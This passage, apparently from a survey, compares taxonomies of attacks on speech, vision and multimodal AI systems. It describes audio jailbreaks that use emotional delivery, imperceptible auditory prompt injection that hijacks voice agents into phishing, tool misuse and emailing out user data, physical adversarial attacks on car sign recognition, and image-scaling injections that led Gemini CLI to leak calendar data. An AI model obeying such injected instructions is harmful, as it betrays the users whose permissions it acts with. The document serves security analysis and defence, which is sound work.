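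Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, isolate the effect of delivery more cleanly by keeping the words the same. They had a synthetic voice speak 95 harmful requests in different ways to Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba. In a neutral tone, 4 requests succeeded, compared with 38 in a panicked tone, 35 in an angry tone and 32 at high speed, each with a single try. Only 11 succeeded with emotional wording in a flat voice, so tone mattered much more than wording. OpenAI's GPT-4o was more resistant, with 15 of the 95 requests succeeding in at least one of six deliveries. Both models date from 2024 and nearly all the speech was synthetic, so the rates may differ for current models and real voices. But the comparison shows that a safety test based on transcripts alone can miss a large effect of delivery.

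### Instructions hidden in a recording

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but in auditory prompt injection an outsider tampers with a recording that an innocent user then gives to the model, perhaps to summarise a meeting or identify a song. This is the audio version of the indirect prompt injection described for text. The outsider doesn't know what the user will ask and must keep the recording from sounding suspicious.

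Meng Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested how well such attacks work on 13 open models. They altered the sound of a recording, rather than hiding a spoken command in it, so that the model would begin its answer with text of the attacker's choice. That text could include an instruction, which the model then carried out as if the user had given it. To a listener, the change resembles the natural echo of a room.

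Meng Chen and colleagues prepared recordings to hijack speech models into six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing ordinary requests, giving false information, passing on phishing links, taking on a different identity, and misusing tools. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on user requests that had not been used to prepare the recordings. SpeechGPT, an older model, was much harder to hijack. It represents all sound with only 1,000 tokens, while two similar models have more than 16,000, and the researchers think the smaller set gives an attacker less room for fine adjustments.

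To carry out the attack, an attacker needs the model's architecture and parameters, which limits who can do it. But some companies publish models closely related to their commercial ones. Recordings prepared on these open models also worked on commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure, which ran sensitive web searches, downloaded files from the attacker's server and emailed out user information. Meng Chen and colleagues reported the weaknesses to both companies.

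This attack is hard to classify. It uses the same method that Carlini and Wagner used on speech recognisers, so by technique it is an optimisation attack with clean-sounding audio. In Feng and colleagues' layers, it would be a signal attack, like jailbreaks that use calculated noise. Neither scheme classifies attacks by who supplied the sound, although the choice of defence depends on this, as it does for text. Since a hijacked agent acts with an innocent user's permissions, it should treat every outside recording as untrusted and ask before it sends an email or downloads a file.

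## Where can a computer vision system be attacked?

A camera lets an attacker reach a system from across the street, without touching it or speaking to it. The clinic's camera works in easy conditions, since patients hold their cards still under indoor lighting. Much of the research on attacks against cameras concerns cars, which have to recognise signs, lanes and other vehicles while moving. The taxonomies in this section come from that research, but most of the stages they describe also exist in the clinic's document reader.

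### From light to a decision

An attacker can target the scene itself by altering an object, for example with a sticker on a sign, or by changing the light that falls on it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier classified it as an 80 km/h sign.

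The lens then focuses the light onto a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive elements. These elements can't tell colours apart, so a mosaic of tiny filters covers them, often in the Bayer pattern, which has one red, one blue and two green filters in each block of four. Many sensors have a rolling shutter, which means they read the grid one row at a time. An attacker can exploit this with a lamp that flickers too fast for a person to notice. The lamp is on while the sensor reads some rows and off while it reads others, which leaves stripes across the picture. Other attacks target the hardware around the sensor. Sound waves can disturb an image stabiliser and blur the picture, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) uses scratches on a transparent camera cover to shift a system's estimates of distance.

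An image signal processor turns the raw sensor readings into a colour picture. It fills in the two colours missing at each point (demosaicing), corrects colour and tone, removes noise and may compress the result. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) showed in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that this step, which research on attacks had long treated as neutral, can destroy an adversarial pattern, strengthen it, or create one from a picture that was harmless before processing. They trained a neural network to imitate each commercial processor, because these processors are closed designs that supply no gradients. They then searched for changes that would fool a classifier behind one camera but leave the same classifier unaffected behind other cameras. The attack succeeded 92% of the time against a chosen processor, and a version aimed at a particular lens succeeded 90% of the time. Security tests of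 a model with one camera therefore may not apply when the model ships with another.

The system then resizes the picture, because most models expect small pictures of a fixed size. If a program shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel in sixteen, an attacker who controls those pixels controls what the model receives, while a person looking at the original mostly sees the pixels that the program discards.

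The model may be a classifier, which gives the whole image one label, or a detector, which finds objects and gives each one a box, a label and a confidence score. An attack on a detector can hide an object, make a false one appear or change an object's label.

A car usually relies on more than one answer from the model before it acts. Tracking software links detections across pictures and keeps an object in memory for a while if the detector loses it. At 25 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in about 2.7 seconds, so a camera that takes 20 pictures a second records the sign more than 50 times. The clinic's reader may take only one picture of a card, which makes the forger's task much easier.

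Many cars also combine the camera with radar or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Gupta and Passerone explain that when the car merges the sensors' data affects security. If it merges the data early, a disturbance in one sensor can spread into the shared picture of the road. If it first makes a separate decision from each sensor's data, it can compare those decisions more easily, but it may lose some of the benefit of analyzing all the data together.

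### Four layers and eight classes

*SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) divides this chain into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation (mainly the image signal processor) and the application, which includes the models and everything that uses their output. It reviews 42 security papers, 38 of which describe attacks (the paper's text gives 35, but its tables list 38). The table below shows its eight classes of attack, with the number of attack papers in each.

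| Class | What the attacker does | Papers | Layers where the attacks take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic physical distortion | Projects or displays a changeable image | 4 | Physical world 3, sensor 1 |
| Static physical distortion | Adds a sticker, print or specially shaped object | 7 | Physical world 6, sensor 1 |
| Targeted light | Dazzles the camera or shines light on an object | 7 | Physical world 5, sensor 2 |
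| Environmental influence | Disturbs the camera with sound or electromagnetic waves | 3 | Sensor 3 |
| Image processing | Exploits or tampers with the handling of the image | 6 | Sensor 1, data preparation 4, application 1 |
| Rolling shutter | Uses controlled light to create stripes | 7 | Sensor 7 |
| Digital distortion | Calculates a harmful change to the image in software | 3 | Application 3 |
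| Timing | Delays the processing of the image | 1 | Application 1 |

Data preparation is the least studied layer, although every image passes through it. Only five of the 42 papers deal with it, four on attacks and one on a defence. The defence processes the raw image through different image signal processors to weaken an attacker's changes, so this layer can also help protect a system.

Fifteen papers cover the sensor layer, but nearly half of them are about the rolling shutter. Kühr and colleagues found no papers on attacks that exploit the colour mosaic, even though carmakers often use special mosaics, and none on attacks aimed explicitly at the processing inside the sensor chip. They also found no papers devoted purely to defences in the physical world or the sensor.

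These figures don't show how common each kind of attack is in the literature as a whole, because Kühr and colleagues left out general work on physical adversarial examples and referred readers to other surveys. One of those, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Donghua Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022), covers 69 papers on physical attacks, so the seven under static distortion are a small selection. The shortage of work on image processing is probably real, since Kühr and colleagues were looking specifically for such work.

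The table shows the layer where each attack takes effect, which an engineer needs to know when deciding which part to redesign. A defender deciding where to put a guard needs to know where the attack enters, which may be somewhere else. Flickering light, for example, enters from the street but takes effect in the sensor. Kühr and colleagues record entry points separately, and these are much more concentrated than the layers. Of the 38 attacks, 32 enter through the physical world, five through software in the application layer, and one through the cable between the sensor and the processor.

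The eight classes are less consistent than the layers. "Targeted light" refers to the attacker's tool, "rolling shutter" to the weakness and "timing" to the result, so a pulsed laser that exploits the rolling shutter fits two classes. The image-processing class includes both false pictures injected into a cable and pictures that change when software shrinks them, which need largely different defenses. Two of the three papers under digital distortion describe attacks that enter through the physical world.

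Kühr and colleagues also rate each attack's risk using ISO 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. They score impact (I) and feasibility (F) from 1 to 4 and combine them:

R = max(1, round(5 × I × F ÷ 16))

An attack with severe impact (4) but low feasibility (2) gives 2.5, which rounds up to a risk of 3 out of 5. (The published formula has a misplaced bracket that would allow only scores of 1 and 5, but the published risk matrix matches the version used here.) Of the 38 attacks, 13 are high risk, 12 medium and 13 low. The result depends heavily on what the attacker has to know. Feasibility is high if an attack scores no more than 13 points for difficulty, and needing white-box knowledge adds 11 points. Simple dazzling attacks therefore often rank above attacks that use carefully calculated stickers.

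Looking at all the layers can reveal a defence that a study of the model alone would miss. Kühr and colleagues pointed a laser at an inexpensive camera from just below a stop sign 10 metres away, and the detector stopped detecting the sign. When they switched the sensor to high dynamic range mode, which preserves detail in very bright scenes, the detector detected the sign again with 99% confidence. The laser also made the detector mistake a building for a train, and the sensor setting didn't correct that error. They tested only one scene, so the result demonstrates a possible remedy but doesn't measure how well it works.

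### Three surfaces instead of four layers

Gupta and Passerone take a wider view. Their taxonomy covers cameras, LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors, and it includes the period before the car reaches the road. It has three attack surfaces, with eight attack vectors spread over them:

- Data: poisoning, and theft of data (exfiltration).
- Models: extraction, logic corruption, membership inference, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from such things as a chip's timing or power use.
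- Inputs: evasion, and man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept or change data on its way between parts of the system.

The attack surfaces come from 16 known attack points in biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers, which, like computer vision systems, have a sensor, a feature extractor, a model and stored data. The analogy works for most stages, but two of the 16 points, "false match" and "false non-match", are wrong results that many attacks could produce, so they don't show where an attack enters the system.

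The two taxonomies hardly overlap, although both have eight categories. Six of Gupta and Passerone's vectors, all those under data and models, have no class in the four-layer scheme. A carmaker that used only the four layers could examine every lens and filter without checking who labelled its training images. Conversely, nearly all of the 38 attacks that Kühr and colleagues classified would count as evasion in Gupta and Passerone's taxonomy. That label would cover a sticker, a flickering lamp and an image that changes when it is shrunk, although the remedies might be a better model, a different sensor and a different resizing program, respectively.

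The three surfaces are also hard to separate. Gupta and Passerone discuss backdoors under both data poisoning and logic corruption, because the attacker tampers with data to change the model. They treat outputs and the connections between parts as valuable but not as separate surfaces. A forged message to the braking software would therefore have to be classed under inputs, even if the camera and the model had both worked correctly.

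They consider inputs the most exposed surface in practice, because anyone can put up a printed sign, whereas poisoning usually requires privileged access to the data. This is a sensible judgement about the effort and access each attack requires, but it doesn't establish how often the sign would make a car do something dangerous.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

Most attacks on vision models search for an adversarial example that differs as little as possible from the original picture. Donghua Wang and colleagues state the problem as

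minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker gives up if the smallest successful change exceeds a limit, ε. Researchers measure the size of the change in three main ways. L₀ counts the altered pixels, L₂ is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel.

The choice of measure makes a large difference. In a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, changing every pixel by 2 gives an L₀ of 10,000, an L₂ of 200 and an L∞ of 2. Changing a single pixel by 200 gives an L₀ of 1, an L₂ of 200 and an L∞ of 200. The two changes are equally large by L₂, but the first is almost invisible and the second is a bright dot.

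In practice, attackers often fix the limit and look for the most damaging change within it. Phan and colleagues use a common method, projected gradient descent, which repeats the step

δ ← δ − α · sign(∇L)

Here L is the loss computed against the attacker's target label, and α is the step size. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and the program clips any change that exceeds the limit.

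### Why the attack often fails on paper

The calculation assumes that the model will receive exactly the numbers the attacker chose. That is true when the attacker can edit the image file. But if the attacker prints the picture and a camera photographs it, the numbers change several times. Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and cameras add noise. Distance and viewing angle determine which pixels the pattern covers, and shadows or passing objects change how it looks. A difference of two brightness levels seldom survives these changes. The calculation may also include changes to the sky or the road behind a sign, which the attacker can't alter.

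Taxonomies therefore separate digital attacks, which change the image data, from physical ones, which change the world in front of the camera. Physical attackers usually give up on invisibility and make a strong change to a small area. Donghua Wang and colleagues distinguish three forms:

- A patch is a flat print that the attacker sticks on an object. It is cheap and easy to apply, but it tends to work only from certain directions.
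- Camouflage covers a solid object such as a car or a jacket, so it can work from more sides.
- An optical attack uses a projector or laser and leaves no trace once the light is off, but daylight can drown it out.

To make a pattern survive the journey to the camera, attackers simulate the journey while they calculate it. The usual method, Expectation over Transformation, tries the pattern at many angles, sizes and brightness levels, and looks for one that works on average. Typical settings rotate it by up to 15 degrees either way and scale it from a quarter of its size to one and a quarter. Another technique penalises colours that printers can't produce. A third penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera is unlikely to record them accurately:

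TV(δ) = Σ √((δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

The sum runs over all pixels, where i and j give a pixel's position. The total is lower for a smooth pattern than for a speckled one.

These methods help, but a physical test still covers only the conditions that the researchers set up. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car. The rates were higher in simulation, and the paper attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), printed posters on the road made a detector see objects that weren't there. The posters worked best at 9 to 10 metres. Closer in, the camera might not capture the whole poster, and farther away the poster filled too little of the picture. The researchers had to train a detector for their own camera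 before running this test, so the result is weak evidence about any system on sale.

Some attacks don't fit the division into digital and physical. *AD²* (2026) adds a third group, "physics-based" attacks, which exploit the hardware with sound or electromagnetic interference. However, *AD²* tested an acoustic attack on an image stabiliser digitally, by blurring the camera images in software. A taxonomy that records only the kind of attack leaves out how the attack was tested, so a reader could easily take the result as evidence about real cameras.

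### From a fooled model to a fooled car

In a self-driving car, a model's wrong answer matters only if the car acts on it. In *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) checked how often researchers test this by reviewing 53 papers from 2017 to 2021 on attacks and defences for self-driving systems. Some papers covered several components, so the review has 63 entries. Only 16 of them (25.4%) included a test of the whole system, in which the car or a simulation of it steers and brakes in response to what it detects. For camera-based object detection, the most common target, the share was 7.4%.

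System-level tests were far more common in research on related machines than in research on self-driving cars. Shen and colleagues report that 100% of attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition and speaker identification included one. The comparison is a little unfair, because a transcript is much easier to check than a car's behaviour. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a self-driving test vehicle can cost $250,000, and many attacks on these vehicles are meant to cause crashes.

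Researchers rebuilt three attacks that hide stop signs from a detector and tested in simulation whether the attacks would make a car run the stop line. The tests covered 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. All three attacks were very effective against the detector itself. One of them, ShapeShifter, made the detector miss the sign in more than 90% of pictures taken within 10 metres. But two of the attacks never made the simulated car run the stop line, and ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph.

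Tracking was the main reason, because the system usually detected the sign from farther away, before the attack became effective, and the tracker kept it in memory. At 10 mph, the sign stayed hidden for enough frames in a row that the tracker dropped it. The results depend on how long the tracker keeps an object that is no longer detected, and Shen and colleagues used recommended settings for this. They also compared detection in the simulator with 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75, so the simulation was a reasonable but inexact guide.

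Errors in a car's models can affect how it drives, but they do not always do so. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites one study in which an attack with more than 70% misdetection had no effect on the full driving system, and another in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted. Lane centring steers continuously, so an error can move the car almost at once, whereas the system has several seconds to detect a stop sign.

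### Tests on cars that people can buy

Ningfei Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of commercial cars covered here, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent-model cars, each from a different popular brand. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign.

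Ningfei Wang and colleagues chose three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had hidden signs from models they were not built for. None of the original teams had published their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with those teams' advice. They prepared each attack on two public detectors because the carmakers' own models are secret. That made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver would have needed it.

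Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed every time, and the other two succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on other models. Both successes were stop sign attacks on the same car. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and had also fooled one commercial car in its original tests, but it never worked here. RP2 had the lowest reported rate, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes.

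Three runs are too few to prove that an attack is reliable, because one that works only 37% of the time will still succeed in all three about once in twenty. The paper also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is better read as a generous upper estimate, because it counts all sales by five brands, to conceal which four the researchers tested, and assumes that one model represents each brand.

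The researchers then looked for the cause of the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign and its position in memory until they had passed it. Ningfei Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

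Such a memory makes signs harder to hide and false signs easier to plant. Suppose there are m moments at which the car could notice and remember a sign, and the attack has the same chance p of working at each. Then

P(hiding works) = pᵐ

P(a false sign works) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and planting a false sign about 97%. An average over all the pictures would give 50% for both.

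The researchers used a more detailed version of these formulas to re-score the three hiding attacks on printed stop signs. The "transfer" columns give averages over six other models.

| Attack | White-box: average over pictures | White-box: with memory | Transfer: average over pictures | Transfer: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
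| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail if it is weak over just one part of the car's approach. In the white-box test, RP2 worked on every picture taken at 25 to 30 metres but on only 10% of those taken at 5 to 10 metres, so the car has a good chance of detecting the sign just before reaching it. The formulas treat each moment as independent, but an attack that works in one picture is likely to work in the next, so they probably make hiding look somewhat harder than it is.

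Memory also can't explain why all the failed attacks on real cars didn't work. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory for stop signs. Differences between the carmakers' secret models and the public detectors may matter just as much. The paper is right to call memory only one potential major factor.

In the risk ratings described earlier, Kühr and colleagues rated SIB as low risk, partly because its inventors assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model. But Ningfei Wang and colleagues fooled the car in all three runs without knowing anything about the inside of its model, by preparing the attack on a public detector. A rating based on the original paper's assumptions can therefore underestimate an attack that transfers from one model to another.

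The tests covered only hiding attacks, although the researchers' analysis suggests that false signs are the greater danger to cars with this kind of memory. They estimate that, with memory included, SIB's version for planting false signs succeeds 64.2% of the time on models it was not built for, compared with 12.4% for hiding. They list one earlier paper that tried a false-sign attack on a commercial car model, a Tesla.

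An attacker may also try to make a car misread a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, in which altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving. None of the speed-limit attacks in the NDSS study worked, but they tried to hide the sign from the car rather than make the car misread it. A car's memory could help an attacker who wants a sign misread, because the car might hold on to the wrong speed limit until it reached the sign.

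## Does sorting by component still work when the components are joined?

The categories for speech, vision and language each describe attacks on one component. When a product joins the components, an attacker can use input to one to change what another does. How well the categories still fit depends on how the engineers connect the components.

### A chain or a shared model

In a chain such as the clinic assistant, separate models turn speech and images into text, and the language model receives only the text. This limits attackers, because a change to a sound or picture can't affect the language model unless it changes the words. But the text doesn't show where the words came from. The speech recogniser produces the same transcript whether the patient says "Send the file to Dr Brown", a radio in the waiting room plays it or an attacker sends it by ultrasound, so the language model can't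 tell these cases apart.

A shared model takes several modalities directly. A vision-language model, for example, cuts a picture into patches, and a part called the image encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. A further step puts these lists into the same format as the embeddings of text tokens, and the model processes everything as one sequence:

(v₁, …, vₖ, e₁, …, eₙ)

When a vision component is joined to a language model, the language model receives vectors computed from the picture as well as vectors computed from the text. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can therefore use gradient methods to alter the picture and steer the language model. The resulting picture vectors don't have to correspond to any words, so a picture can affect the model in ways that no typed message could. As with audio-language models, there may also be no transcript to check.

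Many products share the same few image encoders. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, that a weakness in a popular encoder such as CLIP can spread to every system built on it. CLIP is public, so an attacker can use it to prepare a malicious image without access to the product, then hope the image also works against the product.

Some robots go further and use a single model that turns camera images and spoken or written requests directly into movements. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, describe a robot's control loop in general terms as

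(u, m, o) → s → h → p → a → r → x

The robot takes in the user's task (u), memory and retrieved information (m), and raw sensor data (o). From these it builds a picture of its surroundings (s), reasons about it (h), makes a plan (p) and chooses an action (a). The action changes the robot's state (r) and then the world (x), which the sensors observe again.

If the planner is a separate component, a safety program can check its output p before anything moves. A single model may never produce s, h or p in a form that another program can read, so a defender may have nothing to check before the action itself. Errors also affect later inputs. A robot that misjudges a cup's position moves its arm wrongly, which changes what the camera records next.

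### A letter that gives orders

Suppose the clinic replaces its document reader and language model with one vision-language model, which can also search the records and send messages. Someone adds a line of ordinary print to a referral letter, telling the assistant to send the patient's records to a phone number. The patient holds the letter up to the camera without noticing the line. The model reads every word correctly, and the messaging tool sends the records to a stranger.

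The table shows where this attack belongs in the schemes from earlier sections and what kind of defence each placement suggests.

| Scheme | Category | Defence it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Vision (the four-layer taxonomy) | Static physical distortion | A model that altered objects don't fool |
| Language (by entry point) | Indirect prompt injection through material the model reads | Treating outsiders' text as information, never as orders |
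| NIST | Indirect prompt injection (.015), with a privacy goal | Limits on what the model reads and on the private data it can reach |
| ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration | Breaking the sequence at any step, for example by checking outgoing messages |
| OWASP's LLM list | Prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure | Fewer tools and permissions, and approval before anything is sent |

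The vision category gives bad advice here. Nothing fooled the model about what was on the page, so a more accurate one would be no safer. The chance of a leak is a product of three probabilities:

P(leak) = P(model reads the line) × P(it obeys, having read it) × P(the tool sends the records)

Suppose the old model could read such a line 60% of the time and followed 20% of the lines it read, and the tool sent every message the model generated. The risk would be 12%. A newer model that read 95% of the lines and followed the same share of them would raise the risk to 19%. If a nurse had to approve each message and caught nine out of ten bad ones, the risk would fall to 1.9%.

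The other four schemes broadly agree about the defence but leave out different things. All four treat the letter as a problem of language, although nobody typed or spoke a word. OWASP's categories point most directly to the clinic's mistake of letting a model with access to records send messages unsupervised. They don't show that the instruction came in through a camera, so a tester who relied on them might try only typed attacks. This would be a serious gap, since Invicti calls instructions hidden in images, audio and video a mostly undefended route.

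### Instructions that appear only after resizing

Anybody who read the letter carefully would have found the extra line. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images, made by the security company Trail of Bits, in which nobody could find the instructions at full size. The images look harmless until a product shrinks them, which makes the instructions readable. The failure occurs during resizing, before the image reaches the model, which then correctly reads what it receives.

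The weakness is the one described earlier for vision systems. Newer models often accept pictures of different sizes, but the software around them may still shrink large ones. Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on several products, including Google's Gemini web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the Genspark agent. In Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, the screen kept showing the full-size picture while the model worked from the small one.

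The most serious result was on the Gemini CLI, a tool for using Gemini by typing commands. When a user uploaded an innocent-looking picture, the agent sent data from the user's calendar to the attacker's email address. This was possible because the software shrank the picture, showed no preview of the result, and was connected to a service, Zapier, whose default settings let every action run without the user's approval.

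None of the three features would do much harm alone. Shrinking a picture is fairly safe if the model can only describe it, and the missing preview matters only if the shrunken picture differs from the original. Automatic approval is reasonable as long as every instruction comes from the user. If three teams had each reviewed one feature, all three features could have passed.

The attack also makes the vision categories useful again. The four-layer taxonomy has a class for attacks on image processing, which leads an engineer to the resizing step. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* classifies it as indirect prompt injection, which is also right and leads to the agent's permissions. Trail of Bits recommends fixes in both places. It advises developers to avoid shrinking images, or at least to show users exactly what the model receives, and to require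 the user's explicit consent before text in an image can start a sensitive action. It considers limits like this consent requirement the strongest defence, presumably because they also work against visible instructions.

These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how reliable it is, because no success rates were given. Audio input may have the same weakness, because software also converts recordings before a model receives them. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the same research, lists audio transformations among the processing steps that can become routes for prompt injection.

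### Flaws in the model and flaws in the machine

Flaws can also combine across the layers of a computer system. *SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) studies "compound" AI systems, which join several models with other software. It divides them into an application layer (models, document databases and tools), a software layer (frameworks and code libraries) and a hardware layer (processors, memory and network connections).

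Bit flips are a simple example. An attacker can disturb a memory chip so that a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. A few random flips may do no noticeable harm to a model with billions of parameters, and calculating which bits matter most does not by itself change the model. But an attacker who does the calculation first can do great damage with the same number of flips.

In other cases, one attack provides what another needs. Someone who wants to plant false documents in a company's database has to be able to write to it, which administrators normally prevent. A flaw in the software that connects the model to the database may let an outsider write to it anyway. Similarly, copying a model is easier for someone who knows its architecture, which the hardware's memory traffic or power use can reveal. An analyst who rates each attack by its own requirements will therefore underestimate some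 combinations.

Safety guarantees may also fail when components are joined. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study in which a language model trained with differential privacy leaked training data once it was part of a larger system. The guarantee covered the model's training but not what the surrounding software revealed.

Some of the new combinations that Banerjee and colleagues propose are less convincing. In one, an attacker with physical access to the hardware installs a false fact-checking component, then flips bits so that the wrong part of the model answers a question. Anyone who can install components in the system has easier ways to spoil its answers. The paper discusses this attack only qualitatively, so the attack is best read as a warning about what to look for.

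Their classification makes little use of modality. They sort attackers by four levels of access, from remote use of the software to physical possession of the hardware, and arrange the steps of each attack according to MITRE's ATT&CK. This suits their subject, since a flipped bit in a vision model is the same event as one in a speech model. However, the scheme is less useful for describing how a picture or a sound misleads a model.

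### Twelve surfaces for robots

Liu and colleagues tried to separate the place where an attack enters from everything that follows. Their taxonomy covers robots and other "embodied" agents that use large AI models to act in the physical world, and has twelve attack surfaces in five layers. The table lists these with the number of attack and defence papers they had assigned to each surface by 15 August 2026. They collected 58 attack papers and 61 defence papers, and a paper can count towards several surfaces.

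| Layer | Attack surface | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | 1. Models, training data and suppliers | 16 | 12 |
| External input | 2. The user's instructions | 15 | 8 |
| External input | 3. Context, memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |
| External input | 4. Meaningful content in the surroundings, such as signs | 10 | 5 |
| External input | 5. Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
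| External input | 6. The robot's record of the world and its own position | 4 | 8 |
| Cognition and decision | 7. Reasoning and internal representations | 12 | 10 |
| Cognition and decision | 8. Plans and goals | 17 | 22 |
| Cognition and decision | 9. Actions, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | 10. Connecting software, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | 11. Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
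| Physical execution and availability | 12. Control of movement, and stopping or freezing | 5 | 18 |

Many attacks touch several surfaces, so the taxonomy needs a rule for choosing one. Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first thing that the attacker directly corrupts. They write an attack A as

A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

where B₀ is the first boundary that the attacker breaches, M is the method, P is the path that the attack then takes through the system, and E is the final effect. Only B₀ decides the category. In practice, the analyst goes through twelve questions in order, one for each surface, and stops at the first "yes".

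A backdoor with a visual trigger belongs to surface 1 because the attacker corrupted the training first, even though the trigger later arrives through the camera. An attack that uses a malicious instruction to make a robot hit someone belongs to surface 2. Surface 12 covers only attacks that interfere directly with the robot's movements or its ability to keep working.

The rule also separates two kinds of attack that place something in front of a camera. If the robot correctly reads a printed sign and wrongly obeys it, the attack belongs to surface 4. If a pattern makes the robot misperceive an object, it belongs to surface 5. Liu and colleagues make this distinction because the defences differ. Defending surface 4 requires control over which sources may give orders, while defending surface 5 requires more robust perception. The clinic's letter would go under surface 4, which avoids the bad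 advice that comes from classifying it as a vision attack.

Spoken and typed commands share surface 2 because both come through the channel authorized to give the robot its tasks. Speech recognition has no surface of its own. The taxonomy classifies inputs mainly by role, not modality, so a jailbreak is the same kind of attack whether the user types it or says it aloud. Sound appears separately only at surface 5, alongside pixels and laser measurements, when the attacker corrupts the signal itself.

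Sound also makes the rule difficult to apply. Suppose a radio near the robot plays "open the door", and the robot hears it correctly and obeys. If the microphone is the robot's normal channel for commands, this looks like surface 2. But the radio isn't the user, and the case closely resembles the printed sign at surface 4, whose listed examples are all visual. The classification depends on whether the robot is supposed to know who is speaking, which makes speaker identification relevant again. An ultrasonic command is similarly hard to classify. It uses the command channel, so an analyst who takes the questions in order may stop at surface 2, although the most direct remedy is a better microphone.

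The paper counts add up to 149 for 58 attack papers, or about 2.6 surfaces per paper, because Liu and colleagues also count surfaces that an attack reaches later. They count RoboPAIR, a program that searches for prompts to make robots misbehave, under user instructions, plans and actions, although it enters through instructions. The 29 papers on actions therefore don't show that half of all attacks start there. Similarly, the 29 on perception include attacks with printed commands that the camera read correctly. Liu and colleagues warn that their figures measure how much researchers have studied each surface, not how dangerous it is.

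### OWASP's list for agents

Practitioners have moved towards roles as well. The companion to OWASP's LLM list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, is for models that act on their own, with tools and with memory that lasts between sessions. OWASP released it in December 2025 after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. Its ten entries are:

1. **Agent goal hijack:** malicious input changes what the agent is trying to achieve.
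2. **Tool misuse and exploitation:** the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
3. **Identity and privilege abuse:** an attacker exploits the agent's accounts and permissions.
4. **Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities:** a tool, model or other part from outside is unsafe.
5. **Unexpected code execution:** the agent runs code that nobody meant it to run.
6. **Memory and context poisoning:** false or malicious material stays in what the agent remembers or looks up.
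7. **Insecure inter-agent communication:** an attacker forges or alters messages between agents.
8. **Cascading failures:** one agent's error spreads through others.
9. **Human-agent trust exploitation:** people accept an agent's harmful advice or requests because they trust it.
10. **Rogue agents:** an agent departs from its intended purpose and acts harmfully.

None of OWASP's entries is specific to one modality. The clinic's letter starts as goal hijack and becomes tool misuse, and it would be classified the same way if the instruction came by email or in a recording. OWASP therefore doesn't need to add an entry when agents start to process video.

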